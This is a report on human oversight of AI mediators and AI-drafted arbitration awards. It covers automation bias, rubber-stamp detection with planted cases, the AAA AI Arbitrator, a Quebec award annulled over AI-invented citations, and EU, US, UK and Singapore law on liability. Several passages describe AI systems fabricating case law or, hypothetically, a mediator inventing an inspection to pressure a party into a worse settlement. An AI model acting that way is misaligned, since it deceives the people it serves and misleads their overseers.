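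*AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update by the same three researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds a similar pattern. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the work, though this is a correlation and dividing the work may not be the cause. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers.

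Better software can make the person using it perform worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier research in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI, a phenomenon known as "falling asleep at the wheel".

Overseers may also share the system's faults. In a European Commission study, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed discriminatory AI advice as readily as advice from a system designed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab, which ran the study, reports that professionals often put their company's interests above fairness. On a platform, an overseer whose employer depends on a building firm's 200 cases a year might see nothing wrong with prices that favour the firm.

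### What carries over to mediation

None of these experiments put an overseer in charge of a queue of AI-mediated disputes. The radiologists and programmers also worked on problems that had a correct answer, and mediated disputes often don't. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that without a known right outcome, it is hard to tell whether a machine has unduly influenced someone. If an overseer approves $14,200 in the contractor's case, nobody can prove automation bias, because people can reasonably disagree about a fair price.

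Other faults on a platform have a right answer, such as whether an inspector found damp or the software invented it, and whether the contractor's Friday deadline was secret or he had agreed to share it. The findings about missed errors probably apply best to these faults, and an owner can test overseers on them.

The parties provide a second check that the radiologists' patients did not have, because they can refuse a bad proposal even if the overseer approves it. This protects the homeowner from obviously bad terms, but not from a hidden pattern of lopsided prices or a threat made off the platform. Overseers should concentrate on what the parties cannot see or safely report.

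The meta-analyses also measure average performance, while an overseer's main job is to prevent rare harm. A person who made most proposals slightly worse could still be worth having if they stopped the few threats. A better design would keep that person away from routine proposals. Software can calculate where 400 prices fall between the stated limits faster and more reliably than anyone, while a trained mediator is probably better at noticing fear in a caller's voice. This division of work fits the findings about stronger partners, although nobody has tested it on a dispute platform.

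### Conditions for real supervision

Overseers first need enough time to review each case, because the other conditions are useless without it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor, describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without a proper check. A platform should set the number of cases per overseer from measured reading times and accept new cases more slowly when the queue grows.

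People lose competence if they only approve the software's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software security, proposes regular practice without the machine and a test of how many planted faults reviewers find unaided. For overseers, the practice could mean mediating a few cases a month themselves. Training should include real examples of the software's failures. The EDPS says this can reduce automation bias, though Green cautions that training does not eliminate it.

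Managers can prevent overseers from using their formal authority to overrule software. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, and advisers were allowed to change its decisions. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An overseer needs written permission to hold any proposal without asking a manager, and a switch that stops the software in every case at once. The owner should run a practice stop and measure how long it takes, since a switch that nobody has used may not work.

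The overseer also needs information that does not come from the AI mediator. A summary by the same software that wrote the proposal is likely to repeat the proposal's mistakes, so the screen should show the original messages and documents first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the contractor's case, the overseer would read the file, write down a fair range and only then see the AI's figure of $14,900. This takes longer, so it makes sense for flagged cases and the random sample but not for all 400 cases.

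The system should record each disagreement a reviewer has with it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared by people and AI agents, would keep the original output, the changes, the reviewer's name and reasons, and the time. It also separates edits that improve the wording, such as softening a sentence, from those that replace the decision, such as changing $14,900 to $13,500. If most edits only change the wording, the owner can adjust the mediator's style, but if reviewers often change the price, the owner needs to fix how the mediator chooses its terms.

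### Signs of a rubber stamp

A log of approvals can show that nobody is really supervising. In the invented month, 16 of the 54 flagged cases are harmful, so a careful overseer should intervene in about 30% of them. An overseer who intervenes only once has probably missed 15 harmful cases. The time spent on each case is also evidence. Even a short case with 3,000 words of chat takes about 12 minutes to read, so if the log shows an average of 40 seconds per case, the overseer cleared the whole queue in 36 minutes instead of 13.5 hours.

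A low override rate alone does not show whether overseers are reviewing proposals properly. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, which the EDPS notes could reflect trust in a good tool or a lack of independent judgement. The override rate becomes informative when compared with the software's error rate, which the platform can estimate from its random audits. A quota for overrides would be a mistake, because overseers could meet it by changing harmless proposals.

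Averages can also hide neglect of one type of case. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a recruiting manager who studied the candidates that software had marked green but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treated those rejections as fully automated, even though the manager had clicked the button. A platform should therefore report reading times and interventions separately for each type of alert, for unflagged cases and for each overseer. Parties have an interest in these figures too. When the AAA announced its AI arbitrator, the law firm Travers Smith noted that the AAA had not said if parties would be told whether the human reviewer had confirmed or overturned the draft.

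Planted cases are a more direct test. Airport scanning software similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A platform could add invented disputes to the queue, with a leaked secret in one and a threat in another, and block any message before it reached a real person. Overseers should know that the platform plants cases, but not when.

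Ten planted cases a month are too few to judge an overseer quickly. An overseer who catches eight of ten could have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%, so the owner should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions. In the meantime, a second overseer can read some of the same real cases without seeing the first one's decisions. The two can then discuss any disagreements, and a threat that only one of them noticed is worth adding to the training examples.

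## Passing from failed talks to a decision drafted by AI and signed by a person

Some of the 400 cases in that hypothetical month will end without a settlement, however good the overseer is. If the contractor and the homeowner have agreed to arbitration, someone then has to decide what the homeowner owes. The homeowner could have rejected a proposal to settle for $14,900, but would have to pay an award of that amount.

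Courts offer little protection against a mistaken award. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton explains that US judges can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, and generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning. Most safeguards therefore have to work before the arbitrator signs the award.

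### Why the overseer should not decide the case

Much of what the overseer already knows about the case should not affect the result, although asking them to decide it would save time. They have seen that the homeowner would pay up to $15,000 and could mistake this for an admission of owing that much, when $3,000 of it is to avoid the cost of a defence. They also know that the contractor would take $12,000 and has wages due on Friday, neither of which has any bearing on whether the cupboards were badly fitted.

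Private sessions can also contain accusations the other side has never heard. Suppose the contractor told the AI mediator that the homeowner kept changing the design. If the overseer believes this and decides on that basis, the homeowner loses on a point they had no chance to answer. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* describes an English case, P v D, in which the High Court set aside an award because it relied on a finding nobody had put to the relevant witness.

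The prospect of a later judgment would harm the talks too. A contractor who expects the overseer to decide the case has good reason to hide the $12,000 limit. And if the overseer suggests $13,500, both sides may take it as a preview of the award and feel they have to accept.

The safest remedy is a decision-maker who had no part in the talks. That person has to read the file from the beginning, which might take several hours, but the parties can speak freely in mediation. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the parties can pause an arbitration for up to 30 days to try mediation. The arbitrator must disclose past relationships with the parties, and the AAA replaces an arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias. But the rules do not expressly bar a mediator from returning as the arbitrator, so the parties should rule this out in writing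 before they pause.

The platform should also seal the mediation records from a fresh arbitrator, including the private chats, stated limits, proposals and votes. Each side should then file whatever it wants the arbitrator to read, with a copy to the other side. The AAA's rules similarly limit the arbitrator and the software to what the parties submit. The seal has to cover software because an AI system that can search the mediation chats could let the $15,000 limit influence a draft award without the arbitrator noticing. The same AI model can both mediate and draft the award if the drafting system has no access to the mediation files and nobody has trained it on them.

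Prior consent is the weakest remedy. Two firms might reasonably agree, to save money, that their mediator will decide whatever they cannot settle. But if they agree before the talks, they will hold back private information during them, and if they agree afterwards, neither will know what the other has told the mediator. So they should also agree that the mediator must disclose, before deciding, any private information that could affect the award. A building firm should not be able to impose this arrangement on a homeowner through its standard contract.

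### How the AI Arbitrator works

The AAA launched its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. According to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026), the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

Both sides have to opt in. The claimant pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fee and the arbitrator's pay, and gets it back if the other side refuses. A counterclaim costs another $2,500. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the product's web page, sets out the process:

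1. Each side files its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and that side confirms or corrects the summary.
2. The software summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues. Both sides can comment, and the arbitrator sees their comments.
3. The arbitrator edits the software's summaries of the key issues and gives it feedback on its analysis of each one.
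4. The software drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing.

Under the AAA's rules, the parties consent to the AI Arbitrator making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews, revises if necessary and finalises. The AAA says the software does not decide cases on its own, but whether a person decides the case depends on how seriously the arbitrator takes the review.

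The parties can correct the software's account of what they said, but they never see the draft award or the software's analysis of the issues. If the draft cites a case that does not exist, only the arbitrator can catch it before the award is issued. After that, the parties have ten business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The AAA could reduce this risk with little effort by showing both sides the list of authorities before the arbitrator signs.

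The software also selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster, and the rules do not specify how. Arbitrators who often rewrite drafts take longer, so a selection method that favoured speed could gradually shift the reviewing to arbitrators who seldom object. Choosing at random among qualified arbitrators would avoid this.

Parties who want to keep their right to refuse the award can agree at the start that it will be advisory. Neither side can then use it as evidence in another proceeding. On a negotiation platform, an advisory award could serve as a final mediator's proposal before a binding decision.

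### The claimed savings

The AAA claims that its tool resolves disputes 20–25% faster and saves at least 35% of the cost. It calls these "early results" and does not give the number of cases. Akin reported the same figures in February 2026 as the results of trials of the tool. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had still not issued its first award in March. The figures therefore came from tests, not from disputes in which real parties had received an award.

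Akin also reports a projection of 30 to 45 days for a case that normally takes 60 to 75, which would be a cut of 40–50%, about twice the claimed saving. This looks hard to achieve under the AAA's own deadlines. The respondent has ten business days to agree, and each of three rounds of submissions can take another ten. If both sides use all their time, eight weeks pass before the arbitrator receives a draft.

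Quinn Emanuel attributes the lack of awards partly to the need for both sides to agree. The law firm Dechert expected the tool to cover other types of dispute later in 2026, and a headline on the American Arbitration Association's home page refers to its "Expansion into Commercial Disputes". Covering more types of dispute will bring in more cases only if respondents opt in.

### Trying out a decision in advance

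In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which uses the AI Arbitrator's methods to predict a decision. One party uploads its submissions and receives a non-binding simulated decision. The announcement covered construction disputes decided on documents, and Dechert reported that a version available in June would also cover commercial ones.

A prediction could help someone with unrealistic hopes to settle. But the simulator uses only one side's submissions, so it could also raise those hopes. If a simulation raised the contractor's estimate of winning the $20,000 from 70% to 90%, the least the contractor would accept would rise from $12,000 to $16,000. The homeowner would still pay no more than $15,000, so the zone of possible agreement would disappear. An advisory award is a better guide because both sides have filed their evidence, but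 it costs $2,500.

If the AAA allows repeated runs, a building firm could also try several versions of its brief, see which wins and file that version in the real arbitration. The AAA suggests using the simulator to develop legal strategy. A homeowner with one case is less likely to test several briefs. The AAA could make the arbitration fairer by limiting the number of runs and offering the other side the same number.

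### An award based on invented cases

An arbitrator in Montreal relied on AI without these safeguards. On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled his award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*. Mayer Brown calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

The dispute began with Centre de Santé Osman, which provides housing for adults under contracts with a public health authority. It claimed about 1,225,000 Canadian dollars for places it said were available but unpaid from August 2019 to July 2022. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. A national agreement allowed 90 days for a formal notice of disagreement, but Osman's association, ARIHQ, did not send one until August 2024. The parties had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten, and the case went to Michel Jeanniot. After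 a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim as too late.

Osman and ARIHQ had argued that the 90-day limit was unlawful because Quebec law does not let a contract change the three-year period for bringing a claim. In rejecting this argument, the award cited an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. The article could not be found, and the four decisions did not exist. The reference numbers for the court decisions led to unrelated cases. The earlier arbitral award was cited as an example of a limit in a contract, but a real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code. These were the only authorities supporting the arbitrator's own legal analysis.

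The judge, Martin Sheehan, could not annul the award merely because it was wrong in law. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days, a real decision that would have supported the award better than the invented ones. Sheehan therefore did not find the result contrary to public policy.

Sheehan annulled the award because the parties had not received the procedure they had agreed to. Parties choose an arbitrator for their knowledge and experience, so they are entitled to that arbitrator's own decision. Writing the reasons also matters, because an arbitrator who tries to justify a first impression often discovers that it was wrong. The duty to keep deliberations secret is meant to ensure that the award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion. Sheehan also cited the maxim "he who decides must hear", under which a party has had a real hearing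 only if the person who hears the case also decides it.

An arbitrator can still use researchers, clerks and translators, and can consult colleagues. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the limit is reached when someone or something else takes over the reasoning and writing. The health authority cited cases in which immigration officers had used the program Chinook, but Sheehan noted that the evidence in those cases showed the officers had made the decisions themselves. The health authority also objected that no expert had shown that Jeanniot used AI. Sheehan replied that the claimants had to prove it only on the balance of probabilities, and that the invented legal authorities were enough. He concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

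The use of AI does not by itself void an award. Sheehan expected some awards to survive, for example if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. A court has to weigh how serious the failing was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process and how much it affected the result. Sheehan found that the failing had probably affected the result in this case, because checking the authorities might have led Jeanniot to reconsider. That seems plausible, since another arbitrator had reached a different result on the same question, but a proper search could also have led Jeanniot to the Court of Appeal decision and left him more confident.

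According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot later told Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, the software added support to a decision he had already made, which is less serious than letting it choose the winner. But the losing side still received legal reasons that nobody had checked. An arbitrator who decides a case before using AI therefore still needs to check what it adds.

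### When the parties agree to an AI draft

The Quebec ruling depends on what the parties had agreed. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* suggests that parties could choose to give an AI system part or all of the decision, which would leave very little room to annul the award. But parties who use the AAA's tool agree to a procedure that includes a human review. If an arbitrator signed the draft after 40 seconds, the loser could argue that the AAA had not followed the agreed procedure either.

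Consent may not be enough everywhere. According to Mayer Brown, French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, while in England a party challenging an award would have to show that an irregularity caused substantial injustice. Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would overturn an award in the United States. In January 2026, California's Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, but Horton thinks a categorical ban could conflict with federal law.

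Some lawyers want a stricter rule than Sheehan's. Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, advises decision-makers to keep AI out of their written reasons. This rule would be simple to understand but hard to enforce, because a well-written AI paragraph is harder to detect than an invented case. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the same problem of how to recognise excessive reliance on AI when there is no obvious error.

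### LaPaglia v Valve

An earlier American challenge had weaker evidence. John LaPaglia, a customer of the games platform Steam, took its owner, Valve, to arbitration over allegedly inflated prices. He estimated his losses at $3,266.72. The arbitrator heard his claim with those of 22 other people and rejected it in January 2025. LaPaglia then asked a federal court to set aside the award, alleging that the arbitrator had combined the claims without his consent, refused to hear relevant evidence and outsourced the decision to AI.

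*US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, from the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), describes the grounds for suspicion. The 29-page award arrived 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. The arbitrator had allegedly mentioned that he had used ChatGPT for writing in the past and that he wanted to finish before a trip. LaPaglia also alleged that the award contained facts outside the record, including a claim about the games platform Roblox. He also relied on ChatGPT's assessment that the award was probably AI-generated, which is partly why the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) called his claim "iffy".

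The US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* on 9 December 2025 without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI. The petition raised no question of federal law, so the court could hear it only if more than $75,000 was at stake, and LaPaglia was challenging an award of zero dollars. According to Valve, a court in Washington State had already confirmed the award in June.

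LaPaglia's allegation about facts outside the record was the most useful one, because anyone with the file could check it. A quick award is weak evidence of who wrote it, and a chatbot's guess is even weaker. The ruling also matters for small disputes on platforms. Few of them involve $75,000, so an American user who wanted to challenge an award would often have to go to a state court.

### A checklist for the person who signs

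The AAA's guidance requires arbitrators to exercise independent judgement, check AI output against trusted sources and disclose the tools they use, according to Bloomberg Government. The Quebec and Valve cases suggest how to put this into practice:

1. Read the record before the draft and write down a view first, like an overseer checking a flagged proposal. Half a page on who should win each issue and why is enough.
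2. Open every authority. Check that it exists, that the reference leads to it and that it supports the point. Trace every fact to a document that both sides have seen.
3. Test the opposite result. Write the best argument for the losing side, or have the software draft an award in its favor from the same record. If both drafts sound equally convincing, go back to the documents.
4. Note the changes and the reasons for them, as in an overseer's log, and keep the notes under seal unless a court needs them. The AAA's rules bar the parties from calling the arbitrator as a witness, so these notes may be the only proof of a real review.
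5. Disclose the tool and its tasks before using it, so that the parties can object while there is still time to change the process.

A fixed fee may not cover all this work. Suppose the arbitrator receives $1,500 of the AAA's $2,500 fee and normally charges $300 an hour, which allows five hours. Reading 120 pages at two minutes each takes four hours, and checking 12 authorities at ten minutes each takes two more. That makes six hours before the arbitrator has tested the opposite result. An arbitrator who skips the checks earns more per hour, so the institution should pay for them separately and ask to see the notes.

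### Anchoring on a fluent draft

Even an arbitrator who follows the checklist may find it hard to disagree with a finished draft. The draft orders the issues, proposes a figure and gives several pages of reasons, and a reader can agree with every paragraph without noticing that an argument is missing. Expertise may not help much, since automation bias affected even the very experienced radiologists. Flaws in an argument are often easier to notice when writing it than when reading it, so a reviewer also misses the benefit of writing that Sheehan described. The AAA's process helps a little by letting the arbitrator correct the analysis before the draft exists, but the software has already framed the issues by then.

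Akin points out that human arbitrators are not perfect either and that high costs can lead people to drop claims or settle on bad terms. For example, a contractor with a 70% chance of winning $5,000 has a claim worth $3,500 on average. If arbitration costs $4,000, the contractor may drop the claim and get no decision, but if an AI draft cuts the cost by 35%, to $2,600, the claim is worth bringing.

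But the AAA's figures measure time and money, not whether the awards are right. A fault in the software could also affect every draft, while one arbitrator's bad habit affects only that person's cases. If the 1,500 awards used in training undervalued a certain kind of defect, the drafts probably would too.

The case for AI drafting is therefore strongest in small disputes where the documents contain most of the relevant evidence, and weaker in disputes over spoken promises. Quinn Emanuel reports that sceptics doubt software can judge a witness's credibility, and an arbitrator who only reads a draft cannot judge it either.

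An institution could measure anchoring by giving two groups of arbitrators the same closed files, one group with no draft and the other with a draft that reaches the wrong result. If the second group made the wrong decision much more often, the institution should hide the draft until the arbitrator has recorded a provisional decision.

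## Meeting legal duties and deciding who answers for a bad settlement

An arbitrator signs an award and so takes responsibility for it, but when two parties settle with the help of an AI mediator, only the parties sign. If a contractor settling with a homeowner accepts too little because the software got a fact wrong, the model's developer, the platform, the overseer and the homeowner can all deny fault. Recent laws mostly require platforms to tell people about the software and give them access to a human. Who pays for a mistake still depends largely on the older law of contract and negligence.

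### Notice and human review in EU consumer disputes

The most specific rule is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), which amends the 2013 directive on consumer disputes. A dispute body that uses automated means in its decision-making must tell the parties so in advance, in a clear and accessible way. Either party can then ask for a natural person at that body to review the outcome, and the body must tell them about this right. The reviewer must be as qualified, independent and impartial as anyone else who handles disputes there.

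The directive entered into force on 19 January 2026, as EAPIL's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes* notes. Member states must pass the necessary laws by 20 March 2028 and apply them from 20 September 2028.

The directive covers contract disputes between a trader and a consumer who lives in the EU, but not disputes between two firms. It applies only to dispute bodies on an official national list, so a private platform not on a list could mediate the contractor's case without giving notice or offering a review under the directive.

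"Decision-making" here includes anything that influences whether the body takes a case or how the case ends, but not purely administrative or technical tasks. The technology does not have to be AI, so a listed body that let a blind-bidding formula set the price would probably have to give notice.

It is less clear whether an AI mediator's proposal counts, because the parties, not the dispute body, make the decision. But the directive also covers bodies that only bring people together, and a $14,900 proposal influences the outcome. A platform would be wise to give notice and offer a review either way.

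The directive sets no deadline for requesting a review and does not define what the reviewer may change. These gaps matter little for an imposed decision, because the reviewer can replace it. But a signed settlement is a contract that also belongs to the other party, so in mediation the platform should offer the review before anyone signs.

### When the AI Act treats a dispute system as high-risk

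The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk. Point 8(a) of its Annex III includes systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, limits the second group to systems used in procedures whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

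The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these words to examples. Software that drafts decisions in small claims is high-risk and does not qualify for any of the Act's exemptions. That would presumably include a tool like the AAA's AI Arbitrator if an institution used it in the EU. Software that only sorts incoming claims by type can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also recommends whether to admit a case, even if staff check the recommendation. Point 8(a) does not cover tools that the parties use for themselves, so it would not cover the contractor's own bargaining agent.

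According to the draft, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, so adding a human overseer does not take it out of that class. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from being high-risk. The amount of human involvement can still help to show that the software performs only a narrow or preparatory task.

Most AI mediators appear to be outside the class, because the draft excludes procedures that end in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. This exclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the draft also leaves legal effects to national law, to be checked case by case, and notes that parties can have a court make a mediated settlement enforceable. The lack of legal analysis is a second argument for excluding a mediator like Adri. By contrast, software is included even if the procedure's outcome binds only the trader.

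A platform that mediates first and drafts an award later also risks having its mediator and drafting tool treated as one system, because the European Commission would combine linked modules if their joint output materially influences a decision. Keeping the mediation files from the arbitrator protects the parties and would also help the platform show that its mediator is separate.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says national authorities are still expected to follow the guidelines. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor.

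The European Union's 2026 amendment to the Act moved the start of the high-risk duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A platform that replaces its language model every few months may struggle to argue that its design has not changed significantly.

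Preparing early is difficult because most of the technical standards do not exist yet. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists one published standard, on quality management, and says the rest are still in development. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is also consulting on a template for the fundamental rights assessment that some users of high-risk systems must complete. This duty is aimed mainly at public bodies and private firms providing public services, so a court using a platform is more likely to have to complete an assessment than a private platform operator.

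In the EU, AI mediators of any risk class must already tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that this requirement took effect in August 2026. An instruction not to mention AI, like the one in Bergen and Kraus's experiment, would be hard to defend on a European platform.

### Decisions about people without a person

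Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

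A proposal that both sides can refuse is probably not such a decision, but an automated refund ruling probably is if its effects are serious enough. The article protects only natural persons, so a contractor who trades under his own name can rely on it but a limited company cannot.

Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply when a human signs the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, decisions may still count as automated if an arbitrator signs each AI draft after 40 seconds.

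### The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore

No jurisdiction in this comparison has a general statute for AI mediators, so platforms have to work with rules written for other purposes.

| | Automated decisions | Who counts as a mediator | Enforcing a private settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal right to human review; some states have their own AI laws | "An individual" in states with the Uniform Mediation Act | Usually by suing on the contract |
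| United Kingdom (England for settlements) | Right to information, human intervention and a challenge after a significant automated decision | No general statutory definition | By suing on the contract, or through a consent order if a case is already in court |
| Singapore | No general right to human review in its data protection law | Statute written around human mediators, with a certification scheme | Court can record it as an order if the mediator or provider is approved |

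American platforms must also avoid misleading their customers. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring $193,000 from DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human one. A platform that advertises its proposed prices as "neutral" without checking them for bias could face a similar complaint.

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules allow more automated decisions, with stricter limits where sensitive data is involved. They define a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so a platform needs evidence that its human review is meaningful.

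Singapore offers the clearest route to enforcement. Under its Mediation Act, the parties to a dispute that has not reached court can apply within eight weeks to have their settlement recorded as a court order. A certified mediator must have conducted the mediation, or a designated provider must have administered it. Mediation by an AI working alone would probably qualify only if a designated provider administered it.

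### What the professional standards add

The International Council for Online Dispute Resolution (ICODR) publishes standards that call for platforms as a whole to be accessible, secure, impartial and open to audit. When AI was involved, an audit should be able to show how the outcome was reached and how much control people and software each had. This is close to what an investigator needs, but the standards are voluntary.

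The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators says in its 2025 guideline on AI that arbitrators should not hand their decision-making to software and that they remain responsible for the whole award. The AAA's guidance for arbitrators, described earlier, is similar. Both are of limited use for an AI mediator, which makes no award.

The AAA also helped to write the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which American mediators widely follow. The first standard is self-determination, which means that parties make free and informed choices about the process and the result. An AI mediator that invents an inspection violates this standard as clearly as a human would, but a professional body can discipline a human member and not software. A platform can partly make up for this by writing the standards into its contracts, so that a breach gives the parties a claim.

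### How a settlement becomes binding

A private settlement binds the parties as a contract only if they agree on reasonably certain terms, intend to be bound and have authority to agree. The mediator's approval does not make it any more binding. Many mediation agreements provide that nothing is binding until both sides sign, which protects someone who types "fine, $13,500" into a chat and then reconsiders.

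Some US states require more. In California, a written settlement from mediation generally has to state that it is binding or enforceable, or that the parties can use it in court. Otherwise, confidentiality rules may prevent a party from proving what the parties agreed to. Minnesota requires the document to state that it is binding and that the parties were warned in writing, among other things, that the mediator has no duty to protect their interests and that signing may affect their legal rights.

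The Minnesota warnings would suit AI mediation anywhere. An AI mediator can easily seem to be on the homeowner's side after a week of politely asking about their worries, and just before signing is a good time to correct that impression.

### When a court will undo one

Courts are reluctant to reopen settlements because people settle to avoid finding out who was right. A contractor who accepts $13,500 and later discovers that the evidence was stronger than he thought is usually still bound by the settlement.

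Misrepresentation is the most promising ground for undoing a settlement when someone made a false statement. In *Zurich Insurance v Hayward* (2016), the UK Supreme Court let an insurer undo a settlement of about £135,000 with a worker who had exaggerated a back injury. A judge had valued his true claim at £14,720. Zurich had suspected the exaggeration from the start but could not prove it when it settled, and the court ruled that this suspicion did not bar its claim.

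Hayward deceived the other party himself. When a mediator makes the false statement, it is harder to undo the settlement because the party who benefits may be innocent. In England, the victim can generally undo the contract only if the other party knew or had notice of the false statement, or if the person who made it was acting as that party's agent. The usual American rule is slightly more generous to the victim, but it still protects a party who had no reason to know of the falsehood and has already given value or relied on the deal.

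A shared mistake is rarely grounds for undoing a settlement, because the false belief has to concern something fundamental to the agreement, and a settlement often puts the risk of uncertain facts on whoever accepts it. Duress requires illegitimate pressure that leaves little practical choice. A threat to publish private photographs could easily qualify. Reminding a party ten times what a trial would cost is bad mediation but probably not duress.

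Consumers have some extra protection against terms they did not negotiate. In *Ibercaja Banco* (2020), the Court of Justice considered a Spanish bank's standard agreement in which a borrower gave up claims against the bank. It held that a consumer can waive an existing claim with free and informed consent, but is not bound by a waiver of future disputes. If AI software added a clause releasing all later claims about the wiring, that clause would therefore be open to challenge in the EU. Courts usually do not review the fairness of the price itself if the wording is plain.

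### Whether the Singapore Convention covers an AI mediator

The UN convention on mediated settlements lets a party enforce an agreement in another country without first suing on the contract. It binds only countries that have joined and covers only international commercial disputes. It excludes consumer, family and employment settlements. The contractor and the homeowner could not use it even with a human mediator, though two companies in different countries might.

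The convention defines mediation as a process in which parties try to settle with the help of "a third person or persons", and software is not a person in any ordinary legal sense. The convention also lets a court refuse enforcement if the mediator seriously breached the applicable standards or failed to disclose reasons to doubt their impartiality, and both grounds seem written for human mediators.

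A court could, however, treat the institution that ran the mediation as the third person and the software as its tool. The definition applies whatever the basis of the process, and a party can use the institution's certificate to prove that mediation took place, so no human mediator has to sign. This argument is plausible but too untested for a company with $2 million at stake to depend on.

The case that the convention covers a settlement is much stronger if a human mediator reads the file, can intervene and signs the settlement. If an overseer signs 400 agreements without opening them, the losing side has an obvious objection. If two companies' agents bargain directly with each other, there is no third person, so the deal falls outside the convention.

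### Who answers for one false sentence

Suppose the AI mediator tells the contractor in a private session that an inspector found damp behind the cupboards, when no inspector has visited. The contractor now thinks he has only a 45% chance of winning the $20,000. After $2,000 in costs, suing looks worth $7,000 instead of $12,000, so he accepts $9,500. Two months later he learns that there was no inspection.

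The false sentence cost him $2,500 compared with going to court on his original estimate, or $4,000 if the talks would otherwise have produced a deal at $13,500. He would have to convince a court of which outcome was likely, and that he would have refused $9,500 if he had known the truth.

The model's developer is the hardest to hold liable. The contractor probably has no contract with the developer, and negligence law seldom compensates a purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on responsibility towards the person who suffered it. The EU's new product liability directive expressly covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a poor settlement. The Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The platform may be able to recover something from the developer under their contract,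 especially if the developer hid a known fault.

The platform is the natural defendant, because it chose the model, wrote the prompts and decided whether to check facts against the case file. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

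That ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares. A platform would reply that it never promised accurate facts about the homeowner's kitchen, and its terms probably exclude liability. Courts can strike down unfair exclusions, but the law tends to protect consumers more than businesses. If the same error had harmed the homeowner instead, the homeowner might therefore have a better claim than the contractor does.

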